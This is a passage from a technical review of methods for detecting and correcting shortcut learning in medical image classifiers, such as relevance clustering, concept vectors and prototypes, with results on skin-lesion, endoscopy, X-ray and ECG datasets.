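Many shortcuts in photographs of skin lesions are separate objects that anyone can recognise, unlike a patient's sex, which affects a whole X-ray. Doctors lay a ruler beside a mole to show its size or draw on the skin with a marker. Some pictures include coloured band-aids, and the magnifying instrument can leave a black circle around the image. An auditor can use LRP to locate such an object and concept-based explanations to identify it.

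In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) tested several of these combinations on ISIC 2019, a dataset of photographs of eight types of benign and malignant skin lesion. They trained a VGG16, a ResNet50 and a vision transformer to classify the lesions.

### Artefacts and the diagnoses they accompany

| Artefact | Origin | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | Real | Only with melanocytic nevi (ordinary moles), the largest class |
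| Ruler | Real | In many classes, notably beside malignant lesions |
| Skin marker | Real | Notably beside malignant lesions |
| Light reflection | Real | Mainly with benign keratosis, a harmless growth |
| Lens border | Planted | 20% of melanoma images |

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) had already drawn attention to the band-aids because they occur in only one class. A model that treats a band-aid as evidence of an ordinary mole could miss a melanoma with a band-aid beside it.

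The lens border is a black frame with a circular opening, similar to the one Rane and colleagues planted to test ICON. To check that the models had learned it, Pahde and colleagues added it to every test image. The ResNet50's accuracy fell from 87% to 28%, and the share of non-melanoma lesions it classified as melanoma rose from 2% to 85%. The other two networks responded similarly. Hiding part of the picture could lower accuracy by itself, but it would not explain why so many images switched to melanoma.

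They ran this test only for planted artefacts. Their evidence that the models rely on rulers and band-aids comes from the explanations.

### Clustering relevance maps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the paper that reported the horse watermark, saves the auditor from reading relevance maps one at a time. The auditor computes an LRP map for every image of one class and usually shrinks the maps to speed up the comparison. As Delzer and Bender explain, the program then builds a graph in which each map is a point and the line between two points is weighted by how similar the two maps are.

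Spectral clustering looks for groups of points that are strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to the rest. It computes numbers called eigenvalues from the graph. If the maps fell into four completely separate groups, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero, so a large jump after the fourth-smallest eigenvalue suggests four groups. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) uses this jump to find well-separated groups of brain scans, averages the maps in each group and plots the groups in two dimensions. A person then has to look at the groups and decide what the members of each have in common.

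The auditor should analyse each class separately. Otherwise the groups may simply correspond to the diagnoses.

Pahde and colleagues applied SpRAy to the ResNet50's maps of melanoma images. They measured the distance between each pair of maps and looked for outlying groups in a two-dimensional plot. Images with a lens border formed a clear group, while images with rulers were scattered across the whole plot.

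This is because a lens border is always in the same part of the image, while a ruler can be anywhere. In the invented example below, a model uses both the ruler and the lesion. The table gives the relevance of three regions of the image and two units inside the network.

| Picture | Left edge | Right edge | Centre | Ruler unit | Lesion unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler on the left | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
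| Ruler on the right | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| No ruler | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The relevance maps of the two ruler pictures have a cosine similarity of 0.2, but each has a similarity of 0.45 to the map of the picture without a ruler, so clustering the maps would separate the two ruler pictures. If the auditor compares the two units instead, the ruler pictures have a similarity of 1 to each other and still 0.45 to the third picture.

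### The same clustering inside the network

LRP passes through every inner layer before reaching the pixels, so the latent relevances require no extra computation. In a convolutional layer, each filter produces one value for every position in the image. Pahde and colleagues treated each filter as one unit and kept only its highest relevance, which discards the position. They used the relevances after the third of the ResNet50's four main blocks.

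This time, clustering latent relevances grouped both the rulers and the lens borders, and the lens group was more varied than the one based on pixel maps. A further analysis found a separate group of images with a different kind of black circle. In the other classes, the clustering revealed band-aids among the ordinary moles, and reflections and skin markers among the benign keratoses.

The latent relevances form a table with one row per image and one column per unit. Comparing rows finds images that the model classifies unusually, and comparing columns finds units that it uses unusually. When Pahde and colleagues compared columns for melanoma, two outlying groups of units responded to rulers and to a bluish tint. For ordinary moles, they found units for rulers, band-aids and white hairs or lines. The ruler units were identical for melanoma and benign keratosis, so finding them does not show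 which diagnosis a ruler favours.

Pahde and colleagues plot these groups but do not count how many of the affected images each group contains. They also knew which artefacts to expect, which makes a group easier to recognise. They did not check whether the lens border would form a group in a network that had never learned it. This matters because, in *Feature salience*, LRP highlighted watermarks even in networks trained without them. An outlying group may also reflect a rare but valid sign of disease, which a dermatologist has to rule out.

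### A separate map for each unit

Once clustering has singled out a few units, the auditor needs to know what they respond to. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) produces a map for each one. It runs LRP down to the chosen layer, sets the relevance of all the other units in that layer to zero, and continues to the pixels. If C is the set of chosen units, the basic rule becomes

Rᵢ = Σ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ, summed only over the units j in C.

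The small network used earlier to compare the LRP rules illustrates the difference. Its inputs were x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, where x2 stood for a hospital tag, and its hidden units h1 and h2 had relevances of 1 and 2.

| Map | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP for h1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| CRP for h2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ordinary LRP | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The ordinary map is the sum of the two CRP maps. It gives the tag no relevance because the tag's two effects cancel, while the CRP maps show both effects. Seeing both can mislead an auditor, because the network's output stays at 3 when the tag is deleted. High relevance on an artefact in one unit's map therefore does not prove that the artefact changes the diagnosis.

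With the basic rule, each map's total equals the relevance of its unit, so the auditor can rank the units by contribution and look at the most important first. CRP also works with the composite rules.

### Choosing example images by relevance

A map of a single picture rarely makes clear what a unit stands for. The usual remedy is to look at the images that activate the unit most strongly. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* proposes choosing the images in which the unit has the highest relevance for a particular class. For a filter, the selection score can be the highest relevance at any position:

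T(x) = maxᵢ Rᵢ(x | class).

The two choices can give different images because later layers may not use a strong activation, or may use it as evidence against the class. In a network trained on everyday photographs, several filters that responded to keys and buttons had partly similar activations on pictures of laptops and remote controls. For "remote control", however, the filters for round buttons had positive relevance and the one for laptop keys had negative relevance. The signs were almost the opposite for "laptop".

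In the high-activation images, another group of filters seemed to respond to white strokes. The high-relevance images showed that the network used them to detect writing, including a faint watermark on pictures of safes. One of these filters also helped the network recognise watermarked pictures of mops, screws and can openers. The same filter helped it recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it would also remove valid evidence. When the researchers switched off the 20 filters most relevant to the watermark in one picture, the network still recognised the safe, so the watermark had raised the score but wasn't needed for the correct answer.

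In the user study with black borders, participants who saw CRP maps with example images of this kind recognised the network that relied on the border in 89% of cases. They also reported reliance in 27% of cases for the network that hardly responded to the border. This false positive rate was lower than the 47% for Grad-CAM, the next-best method, but still high for an audit in which most features are harmless.

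### Prototypes of typical predictions

Searching for outliers works poorly when a shortcut is so common that the model normally uses it. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, developed prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which describe typical predictions as well as unusual ones.

For each training image of a class, PCX collects the latent relevances of one layer in a list, ν. It then fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the lists as a few overlapping clouds:

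p(ν) = λ₁ · N(μ₁, Σ₁) + λ₂ · N(μ₂, Σ₂) + …

Each N is a bell-shaped distribution with spread Σ, centred on a prototype μ. Its weight λ is the share of the class that belongs to it. A prototype is only a list of numbers, so the auditor looks at the training image closest to it and at example images for its most relevant units.

A new prediction is unusual if p(ν) is low, and the difference ν − μ shows which concepts make it unusual. Suppose a melanoma prototype has relevances of 0.1 for "ruler", 0.6 for "ragged border" and 0.3 for "dark colour", and a new image has 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The difference is (0.4, −0.4, 0), so the model relied more on the ruler and less on the ragged border than it does for the prototype.

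Dreyer and colleagues tested whether latent relevances describe predictions better than activations do. They made one prototype for each of eight related animal classes and assigned held-out images to the nearest prototype. With LRP's epsilon rule, 56–71% of the assignments were correct, depending on the network. With the highest activations, 28–40% were correct, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. The composite rule produces better pixel maps, but only 42–57% of its assignments were correct. An auditor may therefore want different rules for clustering and for display.

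In everyday photographs, the prototype for "carton" relied most on a watermark in Chinese, a shortcut that a search for outliers could miss. Cartons with cats inside first appeared as outliers, then became a prototype when the team used more prototypes. The auditor has to choose how many prototypes to use, and the estimate of the spread becomes unstable with few images, which is a problem for rare diseases.

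On ISIC 2019, Pahde and colleagues found a melanoma prototype that clearly used the planted lens border. For ordinary moles, one prototype focused on red skin, which was not among the artefacts they had listed, so a test of the listed concepts would have missed it.

### From a concept vector to a map

Clustering yields a set of images that share an artefact, and these images can serve as the examples for a CAV. Two formulas then connect the CAV to the rest of the dataset and to LRP. If h is the CAV and a(x) the activations of image x, the score

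s(x) = h · a(x)

measures how strongly the image shows the concept. Sorting images by s(x) brings those most likely to contain the artefact to the top.

To find where the artefact lies, the auditor starts LRP in the middle of the network with the relevances

R(x) = a(x) ∘ h,

where ∘ means multiplying the matching entries without adding them up. This amounts to treating s(x) as the network's output. Unit i contributes aᵢ · hᵢ to the score, and the basic rule gives it the share aᵢ · hᵢ / s of a total relevance of s, which is aᵢ · hᵢ again.

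For a layer with three units and the CAV h = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), two photographs might give these results:

| Photograph | Activations | Starting relevances | Sum | Score h · a(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a ruler | (6, 3, 0) | (4, −1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Without a ruler | (0, 6, 3) | (0, −2, 2) | 0 | 0 |

The starting relevances sum to the score in both cases. In the photograph with a ruler, the third unit belongs to the concept but is inactive, so it receives no relevance. LRP then propagates the values 4 and −1 down to the pixels, and if the rules conserve relevance, the map also sums to 3.

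This calculation does not use the diagnosis. The map shows where the layer detects a ruler, and it would look the same if all the later layers ignored rulers. Pahde and colleagues describe a variant that accounts for the diagnosis by replacing the activations with latent relevances for one class, both when training the vector and when computing the score. This variant can distinguish a concept's role as an artefact for one diagnosis from its role as valid evidence for another.

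### Finding the rest of the affected images

The two formulas form part of Reveal2Revise, a procedure for finding shortcuts and then correcting the model. Its detection steps, as Pahde and colleagues extended them, are:

1. Cluster the images or units, and have an expert pick out a group that shares an artefact.
2. Train a CAV to separate the images in that group from the others.
3. Compute s(x) for the images without an artefact label, inspect those with the highest scores and correct their labels.
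4. Retrain the CAV with the corrected labels, and repeat until the labels stop changing.
5. Start LRP from a(x) ∘ h to mark the artefact in each affected image.

The procedure saves the expert from searching the whole dataset by hand. Pahde and colleagues tested the ranking by comparing CAVs with the best single unit in each layer, which they chose using labelled images. The table gives the average precision for one layer of each network, where 1 means every affected image ranks above every unaffected one.

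| Artefact | VGG16: CAV | VGG16: unit | ResNet50: CAV | ResNet50: unit | Transformer: CAV | Transformer: unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Ruler | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| Lens border | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

CAVs did better than single units almost everywhere, and the lens border in this VGG16 layer is a narrow exception. A single unit is equivalent to a CAV with only one nonzero entry, so a well-trained CAV should rarely do worse.

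AUC makes the single units look much better than they are. The VGG16's best unit for band-aids had an AUC of 0.94 but an average precision of 0.29. When few images have a band-aid, even a small share of the many images without one can fill the top of the ranking, and an expert would waste time looking through them.

Some apparent errors were mistakes in the labels. One image near the top of the ranking had no ruler label but did contain a ruler, and a supposedly unmarked image contained barely visible ink. For the planted lens border, a high-scoring "clean" image had a natural black border.

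A good ranking shows only that the layer encodes the artefact. Pahde and colleagues also computed TCAV scores for the lens border, using images that had it. The score differed from 0.5 by 0.34 in the VGG16 but by less than 0.2 in the ResNet50, yet adding the border had made both networks classify more than 80% of the other lesions as melanoma. The distance of a TCAV score from 0.5 is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on a shortcut.

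### Why the maps missed most of the lens border

Pahde and colleagues had added the lens border to the images themselves, so they knew exactly which pixels it covered. They turned each concept map into a mask by keeping the pixels above a threshold, then divided the number of pixels shared by the mask and the true border by the number covered by either one. This overlap was between 0.04 and 0.16, depending on the network and layer. If a border covered 10,000 pixels and the mask marked 1,200 of them and nothing else, the overlap would be 0.12.

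The maps highlighted the edge of the circle, where black meets skin, and left most of the black area blank. Pahde and colleagues conclude that the models recognise the border by its edge. This is plausible because a uniform black area contains no pattern for a filter to detect. The choice of LRP rule may also contribute, since the epsilon rule assigns little relevance to pixels with values near zero. In either case, a map can reveal the artefact despite a low overlap, since an auditor who saw a bright ring around the lesion would probably understand what it was.

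The share of relevance inside the true border was higher, at 32–55%, and earlier layers did better on both measures. The best layer for locating an artefact is not necessarily the best for ranking images. In the ResNet50, overlap fell from 0.16 in the first block to 0.04 in the last, but average precision was about the same in both.

The team considered backpropagation methods such as LRP too unreliable for the vision transformer, so they used SHAP on patches of similar pixels instead. The resulting map can follow an artefact only as precisely as the patch outlines allow.

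### Measuring a concept's effect on one prediction

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) had earlier combined CAVs with Integrated Gradients instead of LRP. This method measures how much a concept contributes to one prediction but does not show where the concept appears in the image, so it complements a map that starts from a(x) ∘ h.

They wanted to correct a weakness of TCAV, which considers only a tiny step along the CAV. A positive sensitivity could mean that adding the concept would raise the class probability from 0.90 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9. Their measure, integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS), adds up the effect along the whole path from a reference point to the image's activations. If the reference is the same image with some of the concept removed, the calculation reduces to

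ICS = F(a) − F(a − λh),

where F is the class probability, h is the CAV and λ sets how much of the concept to remove. For a melanoma image with a ruler, an ICS of 0.3 would mean that removing that amount of "ruler" from the activations lowers the probability of melanoma by 0.3.

In one test, a network learned to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars' colour was unrelated to their direction, so it was no use for the task, and the network classified every test image correctly. TCAV still indicated a significant effect of colour in two of three layers. With a black image as the reference, ICS for colour was close to zero, and ICS for direction was about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones.

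The method needs many example images. When Schrouff and colleagues reduced the number of examples from 30 per unit to 0.1, the difference in ICS between a model that used the concept and one that did not use it fell from 45% to 15%. Medical datasets often have only a few dozen labelled examples for a layer with hundreds of units, so a low ICS may just reflect an inaccurate CAV.

Schrouff and colleagues also asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would classify each of 40 pictures as a zebra. Participants were right 69% of the time without explanations, 65% when they saw only each concept's average effect on the class, and 82% when they also saw its effect on the individual picture. But on the 11 pictures that the network got wrong, which matter most to an auditor, the gain was only from 68% to 74% and was not significant. Participants also wondered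 whether the list of concepts was complete.

### Searching a melanoma model by text

SemanticLens reduces the work of finding example images and naming units. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They built it around CLIP, a type of foundation model that turns pictures and text into comparable lists of numbers, so that a picture of a ruler and the word "ruler" get similar lists.

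For each unit in a layer, the program collects the images that activate it most and uses CRP to crop them to the relevant parts. CLIP converts each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the unit. An auditor can then type in a concept and rank the units by

similarity(unit, "ruler") − similarity(unit, empty text).

The subtraction removes the similarity that a unit would have to any text. Finally, CRP measures how relevant each unit is to each diagnosis.

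Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions to apply this method to a VGG16 that distinguished melanoma from other lesions in ISIC images. They wrote one list of valid concepts, based partly on the ABCDE rule that dermatologists use (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving), and another of known artefacts. Units that match neither list need a closer look because they may encode shortcuts that nobody has named.

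The network had units for valid signs, such as a blue-white veil over the lesion and irregular streaks, but also for rulers, blue band-aids and red skin. The red-skin and band-aid units were highly relevant to the "other" class, and the ruler unit was slightly more relevant to melanoma than to "other". These results fit the groups that Pahde and colleagues found, including the mole prototype with red skin. The agreement is encouraging, but the two studies are not fully independent because the teams overlap and both used images from the same collection.

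Dreyer and colleagues report each unit's highest relevance on the test set. A few unusual images could determine that figure, so it does not measure how often the model relies on a ruler. CLIP's knowledge of dermatology limits how accurate the units' names can be, and a unit that responds to several unrelated things may match no name well.

To test whether they had found the units responsible for the model's reliance on artefacts, the team removed 40 of the 512 units in the layer before the output. Adding one artefact, a reddish hue on the skin, to clean images still reduced accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by over 20%, only slightly less than before the removal. The remaining units must have carried much of the same information, even though their example images had not led anyone to label them as artefact units.

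## Timestamps, pacemakers and brightness in endoscopy and chest X-rays

Shortcuts in other medical images can be harder to isolate than a ruler or a band-aid, because a pacemaker overlaps the chest and a change in brightness affects every pixel. Pahde and colleagues also tested their methods on such shortcuts in endoscopy images and chest X-rays.

The endoscopy pictures came from HyperKvasir, a collection of 10,662 images of the digestive tract, which the team divided into "disease" and "no disease". The 28,878 X-rays came from CheXpert, and the task was to detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. Each collection already contained a possible shortcut, since insertion tubes appear mainly in endoscopy pictures without disease and pacemakers mainly in patients with cardiomegaly. The team also added a timestamp to 10% of the disease pictures and brightened 10% of the X-rays with cardiomegaly.

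They then added the planted artefact to every test image:

| Artefact | Network | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Negative images classified as positive, without it | The same, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | VGG16 | 97% | 68% | 2% | 39% |
| Timestamp | ResNet50 | 97% | 60% | 2% | 48% |
| Timestamp | Vision transformer | 93% | 42% | 1% | 70% |
| Brightness | VGG16 | 83% | 52% | 7% | 58% |
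| Brightness | ResNet50 | 81% | 42% | 9% | 73% |
| Brightness | Vision transformer | 80% | 25% | 12% | 97% |

All the networks had learned the shortcuts, and the transformer depended on them most. The team did not run this test for tubes or pacemakers, so the only evidence that the models rely on them comes from the explanations.

### Shortcuts that do not look unusual

Pahde and colleagues also trained a network on electrocardiograms (ECGs) with a much more common shortcut. They planted one second of constant signal in half the recordings labelled with left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. SpRAy grouped these recordings, but the group did not stand out because it made up half the class. PCX, which describes typical predictions by prototypes, made the shortcut easier to see. In one prototype, which covered half of the test recordings, the model relied on the planted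 signal.

The table compares SpRAy and PCX with the grouping of the network's units. All three worked on latent relevances.

| Shortcut | Network | SpRAy (groups of images) | Groups of units | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | ResNet50 | Clear outliers | A group, but not outliers | One prototype relies on it |
| Insertion tube | VGG16 | A group, but not outliers | A group, but not outliers | One prototype shows it, but no unit matches |
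| Pacemaker | VGG16 | Clear outliers | Outliers | No clear prototype |
| Brightness | VGG16 | Clear outliers | Not found | One prototype relies on it |
| Planted signal | ECG network | A group, but not outliers | Outliers | One prototype relies on it |

PCX had trouble with the pacemaker because images with pacemakers were spread over several prototypes. One unit that seemed to respond to pacemakers was relevant to most of these prototypes, so pacemakers did not form a separate prototype.

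PCX also missed the timestamp in the vision transformer, where all the prototypes seemed to reflect valid signs of disease. This is worrying because the timestamp affected that network the most, making it classify 70% of the healthy pictures as diseased, and an auditor who relied on the prototypes would have approved it.

SpRAy clearly separated the brightened X-rays, but no unusual units appeared in the map of concepts. Even when the team looked up the units that PCX had linked to these X-rays, the example images for those units did not show what they had in common. People tend to look for an object in such examples, but brightness has no shape to find. Still, clustering the images worked better here than TCAV and the attribution methods had on the blurred hand X-rays.

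### Different layers for different artefacts

Once the auditor has examples of an artefact, a CAV can rank the remaining images and LRP can locate the artefact in them. How well both steps work depends on the layer used. The table gives results for four layers of the VGG16, numbered from the input. The first three columns of results show average precision in ranking, where 1 is perfect. The last column shows how well the LRP mask overlaps the true timestamp.

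| Layer | Pacemaker, ranking | Brightness, ranking | Timestamp, ranking | Timestamp, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 13 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Layer 4 was the best layer for finding images with a timestamp but the worst for locating it within the image. It was almost useless for pacemakers, so an auditor who tested only layer 4 might conclude that the network does not encode them.

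The maps located the timestamp far better than the lens border on skin images, where the overlap never exceeded 0.16. A timestamp consists of small, sharp characters, so its edges make up much of its area. Overlap can't be measured for brightness, because brightness has no location.

CAVs also did not outperform single units as consistently as they had on the skin images. In the last block of the ResNet50, the best single unit ranked pacemakers with an average precision of 0.95, compared with 0.77 for the CAV, so the CAV's classifier had not found the best direction. As with the rulers, some apparent mistakes were label errors, where high-ranking X-rays without a pacemaker label did show a pacemaker.

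### Correcting the model to test the audit

Researchers can check an audit by weakening the model's use of the shortcut it identified. If the audit found the right shortcut, the artefact should then have less effect on the model's predictions. Pahde and colleagues compared several ways of weakening a model's use of shortcuts.

The first adds a penalty during further training. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *From Hope to Safety*. With h as the CAV and f as the part of the network after the chosen layer, the penalty for image x is

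(∇f(a(x)) · h)².

The expression in brackets is the sensitivity that TCAV uses, so the training discourages the model from responding to small steps along the CAV.

The second method projects the shortcut out of the activations and needs no training:

a′(x) = a(x) − λ(x) · h.

The number λ(x) gives the image as much of the concept as an average image without the artefact. A third method penalises the gradient at the artefact's pixels, so it needs a mask of the artefact's location.

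The table shows the results for the timestamp. The uncorrected networks were also trained further, but without a penalty. The last column gives the distance of the TCAV score from 0.5, and a distance of 0 suggests that the model does not rely on the concept.

| Network | Correction | Accuracy, no timestamps | Accuracy, all with timestamps | LRP relevance on timestamp | TCAV distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
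| ResNet50 | None | 97% | 62% | 51% | 0.30 |
| ResNet50 | CAV penalty | 97% | 96% | 34% | 0.07 |
| ResNet50 | Projection | 83% | 92% | 18% | 0.11 |
| ResNet50 | Pixel penalty | 97% | 82% | 45% | 0.30 |
| VGG16 | None | 97% | 67% | 26% | 0.34 |
| VGG16 | CAV penalty | 96% | 95% | 13% | 0.12 |
| VGG16 | Projection | 78% | 88% | 7% | 0.05 |
| VGG16 | Pixel penalty | 97% | 96% | 6% | 0.30 |

The CAV penalty almost eliminated the timestamp's effect on accuracy in both networks, which is good evidence that the CAV had captured the shortcut. Projection also helped, but it reduced accuracy on images without timestamps, probably because the CAV's direction also encoded signs of disease. Projecting only the images that seemed to contain the artefact kept accuracy on clean images at 97%.

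Correction also worked for brightness. The CAV penalty raised the ResNet50's accuracy on brightened X-rays from 44% to 79%, close to the 82% on normal ones. Dreyer and colleagues had found a similar effect on hand X-rays, where the CAV penalty raised a VGG-16's accuracy on brightened images from 49.8% to 77.7%. The pixel penalty left it at 49.8%, because the mask for a brightness shift covers the whole image and so cannot separate the shortcut from the bones.

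### When TCAV and LRP disagree

After correction with the CAV penalty, the ResNet50's accuracy hardly depended on the timestamp any more. Its TCAV score was close to 0.5, but a third of the relevance was still on the timestamp, so the relevance map was the more misleading of the two. In the VGG16 with the pixel penalty, timestamps no longer affected accuracy much and their share of the relevance had fallen to 6%, but the TCAV score was misleading because it had barely moved.

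A model can also rely on a shortcut when its TCAV sensitivity is low. For the vision transformer, Pahde and colleagues reported the sensitivity itself, which the CAV penalty reduced from 0.45 to 0.00. But accuracy with timestamps stayed at 42%, and the share of attribution on the timestamp stayed at 21%. In the ECG network, the TCAV score was only 0.06 away from 0.5 before any correction, although the planted signal made the network falsely diagnose hypertrophy in 43% of the recordings without hypertrophy. The CAV penalty cut this rate to 9%, but the score's distance from 0.5 rose slightly to 0.09.

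One reason for these results is that the CAV penalty directly reduces the quantity that TCAV measures. A better TCAV score after such training is therefore weak evidence that the model has improved. Better relevance maps after training with the pixel penalty are also weak evidence, since both the penalty and the maps concern the artefact's pixels.

The CAV may also capture only part of the artefact's effect on the activations. Suppose a timestamp raises two activations, a1 and a2, by 1 each, and the disease score is a1 + a2, so the timestamp raises the score by 2. If the CAV is (1, 0), the penalty can remove the influence of a1 and leave a score of a2. The sensitivity along the CAV is then 0, but the timestamp still raises the score by 1, so a relevance map that highlights the timestamp would be correct.

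In a VGG-16, Dreyer and colleagues found that a version of the Pattern-CAV had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with an artefact's true direction, compared with below 0.6 for ordinary CAVs. The similarity was lower for individual images, so even a good CAV can miss part of an artefact's effect on a particular image.

The TCAV score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so it also stays the same if a correction divides every sensitivity by 100 and nearly removes the shortcut. Sensitivities of 4, −4, 3 and −3 give a score of 0.5, which looks harmless, although the model responds strongly to the concept in every image.

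Projection removes the shortcut from the activations before they reach the later layers, but it leaves those layers unchanged. If the auditor measures the gradient of those layers, the TCAV score may barely change. This could explain why projection raised the ResNet50's accuracy on brightened X-rays from 44% to 76% while the TCAV distance only fell from 0.33 to 0.30.

Relevance maps can also understate the effect of a correction. The CAV penalty requires the layers up to the CAV to stay fixed, so those layers still detect the timestamp afterwards. LRP rules that depend little on the later layers may therefore keep highlighting it. Sixt and colleagues found this weakness was worse in a ResNet-50 than in a VGG-16, and the ResNet-50 did keep more relevance on the timestamp here.

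An auditor who sees such a disagreement should rely on the insertion test, which here is the accuracy on pictures with timestamps.

### Obtaining the labels from SpRAy

The corrections above used labels showing which images contained the artefact. An auditor who has just discovered a shortcut has no such labels and may try to get them from SpRAy's clusters. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a test of this approach on two medical datasets and three others.

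| Dataset | Task | Valid feature | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Find breast cancer metastases in tissue | Cell structure | Colour tint that differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Tell growing ovarian follicles from primordial ones | Layers of cells | Size of the follicle |
| Squares | Tell bright squares from dark ones | Brightness of the square | Brightness of the background |
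| CelebA Smiling | Recognise a smile | Mouth | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Recognise blond hair | Hair | Sex |

The Follicles dataset has 1,507 images, and its shortcut occurs naturally, since growing follicles tend to be larger. For each of the other datasets, Delzer and Bender selected two sets of 1,000 images. In the symmetric set, 98% of each class followed the shortcut, which left ten exceptions per class. In the asymmetric set, half of one class followed the shortcut, and the other class had ten exceptions among 500 images.

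They trained a ResNet-18 on each set. The one trained on symmetric Camelyon17 reached 99% accuracy on validation images with the same bias, but only 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of every combination of hospital and diagnosis.

To label the images, the researchers computed latent relevances with CRP and ran SpRAy with many settings. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so they plotted the images in two dimensions and outlined the groups by hand. They could recognise a good result because they already knew what the shortcut was, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced some of the clusters.

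Even so, they obtained usable labels for only five of the nine sets. Labeling failed on both versions of CelebA Blond and on symmetric Camelyon17. The labels for symmetric Squares were nearly perfect. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 images to the rare group of unsmiling people with an opaque watermark, but only six belonged there.

In the asymmetric Camelyon17 set, SpRAy found a group of 11 images that contained nine of the ten rare cancer images. Surprisingly, it did much worse on the healthy tissue. The published figures imply that about 67% of the labels for those images were correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Rarity cannot explain this result, because the healthy images were split evenly between the hospitals.

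### Why clustering misses the exceptions

Common clustering algorithms often divide a large group instead of separating a small one. Suppose the maps of 490 images are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 10, and ten exceptions lie at 14. The k-means algorithm, set to find two groups, is designed to minimise the total squared distance from the group centres. Separating the exceptions gives a total of about 4,080. Cutting the large group in half and adding the exceptions to the upper half gives about 1,430, so k-means splits the large group.

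Ten images may also have too little in common to form a group. Clustering needs relevance patterns that are consistent within a group and different between groups. To identify a person's sex, a network might use a beard in one picture, make-up in another and hair in a third. Delzer and Bender also used shortcuts that vary continuously. Every CelebA Smiling image had a watermark, and only its opacity differed, so there was no clear boundary between groups. Many follicles were likewise close to the border between small and large.

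Other features can form more obvious groups than the shortcut the auditor wants to find. Some Camelyon17 images had a black bar across part of the picture, and in the symmetric set all the images with the bar showed healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of the hospital's colour. Delzer and Bender count this as a failure, which is fair for a test of labels. In an audit it might be a useful discovery, because the bar also predicted the diagnosis. Delzer and Bender did not test whether the model used the bar.

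Pahde and colleagues had an easier task because their timestamp was either present or absent, and the unusual images were the ones that had it. In Delzer and Bender's symmetric sets, nearly every image in a class followed the shortcut, and SpRAy had to find the few that did not. An earlier benchmark, *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023), also found that methods for inferring such groups perform poorly when shortcuts are subtle.

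### The cost of wrong labels

Delzer and Bender then corrected the networks twice, once with the true labels and once with SpRAy's labels. Besides the CAV penalty and projection, they tested two methods that do not use explanations. Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, and Group DRO gives more weight to groups with large errors. The table shows the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut, using the asymmetric set for Camelyon17.

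| Correction | Camelyon17, true labels | Camelyon17, SpRAy labels | Follicles, true labels | Follicles, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 75.4% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 81.8% | 77.5% | 82.7% | 76.1% |
| Group DRO | 81.0% | 77.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% |
| Projection | 81.5% | 76.5% | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| CAV penalty | 75.1% | 75.8% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

On these two datasets, the average gain fell from 5.8 percentage points with true labels to 1.5 with SpRAy labels. Over all five sets it fell from 10.6 to 7.8. These averages leave out the four sets for which SpRAy produced no usable labels, so they understate the problem.

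Some of the differences are due to chance. Except in Follicles, each rare group had only two validation images for choosing settings, so getting one more of them right raised the average by 12.5 points. On symmetric Squares, where the SpRAy labels were almost perfect, the CAV penalty scored 7.2 points higher with them than with the true labels. On CelebA Smiling it scored 11.7 points lower with SpRAy labels, but another of the top 20 settings would have done about as well as with true labels. The CAV was therefore good enough, and the mislabelled validation images had led to the wrong choice of settings. Projection improved every network despite the label errors, which also suggests that a CAV can work with some wrong labels.

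The most successful correction, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needed no group labels. The method, which Bender had helped to develop, alters each image until the model's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too, and the images in which only the shortcut changed become new training examples. This raised average accuracy on Follicles to 83.9% but did not improve the network for asymmetric Camelyon17. The teacher in these experiments was a second network trained on balanced data, which an auditor would rarely have. In practice a medical expert would have to judge the altered images, and Delzer and Bender could not tell what was wrong with the altered Camelyon17 images.

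## Doctors reading and correcting concept explanations

Most of the people judging explanations in the studies so far were researchers or members of the public. Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) instead showed explanations to five experienced gastroenterologists in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*.

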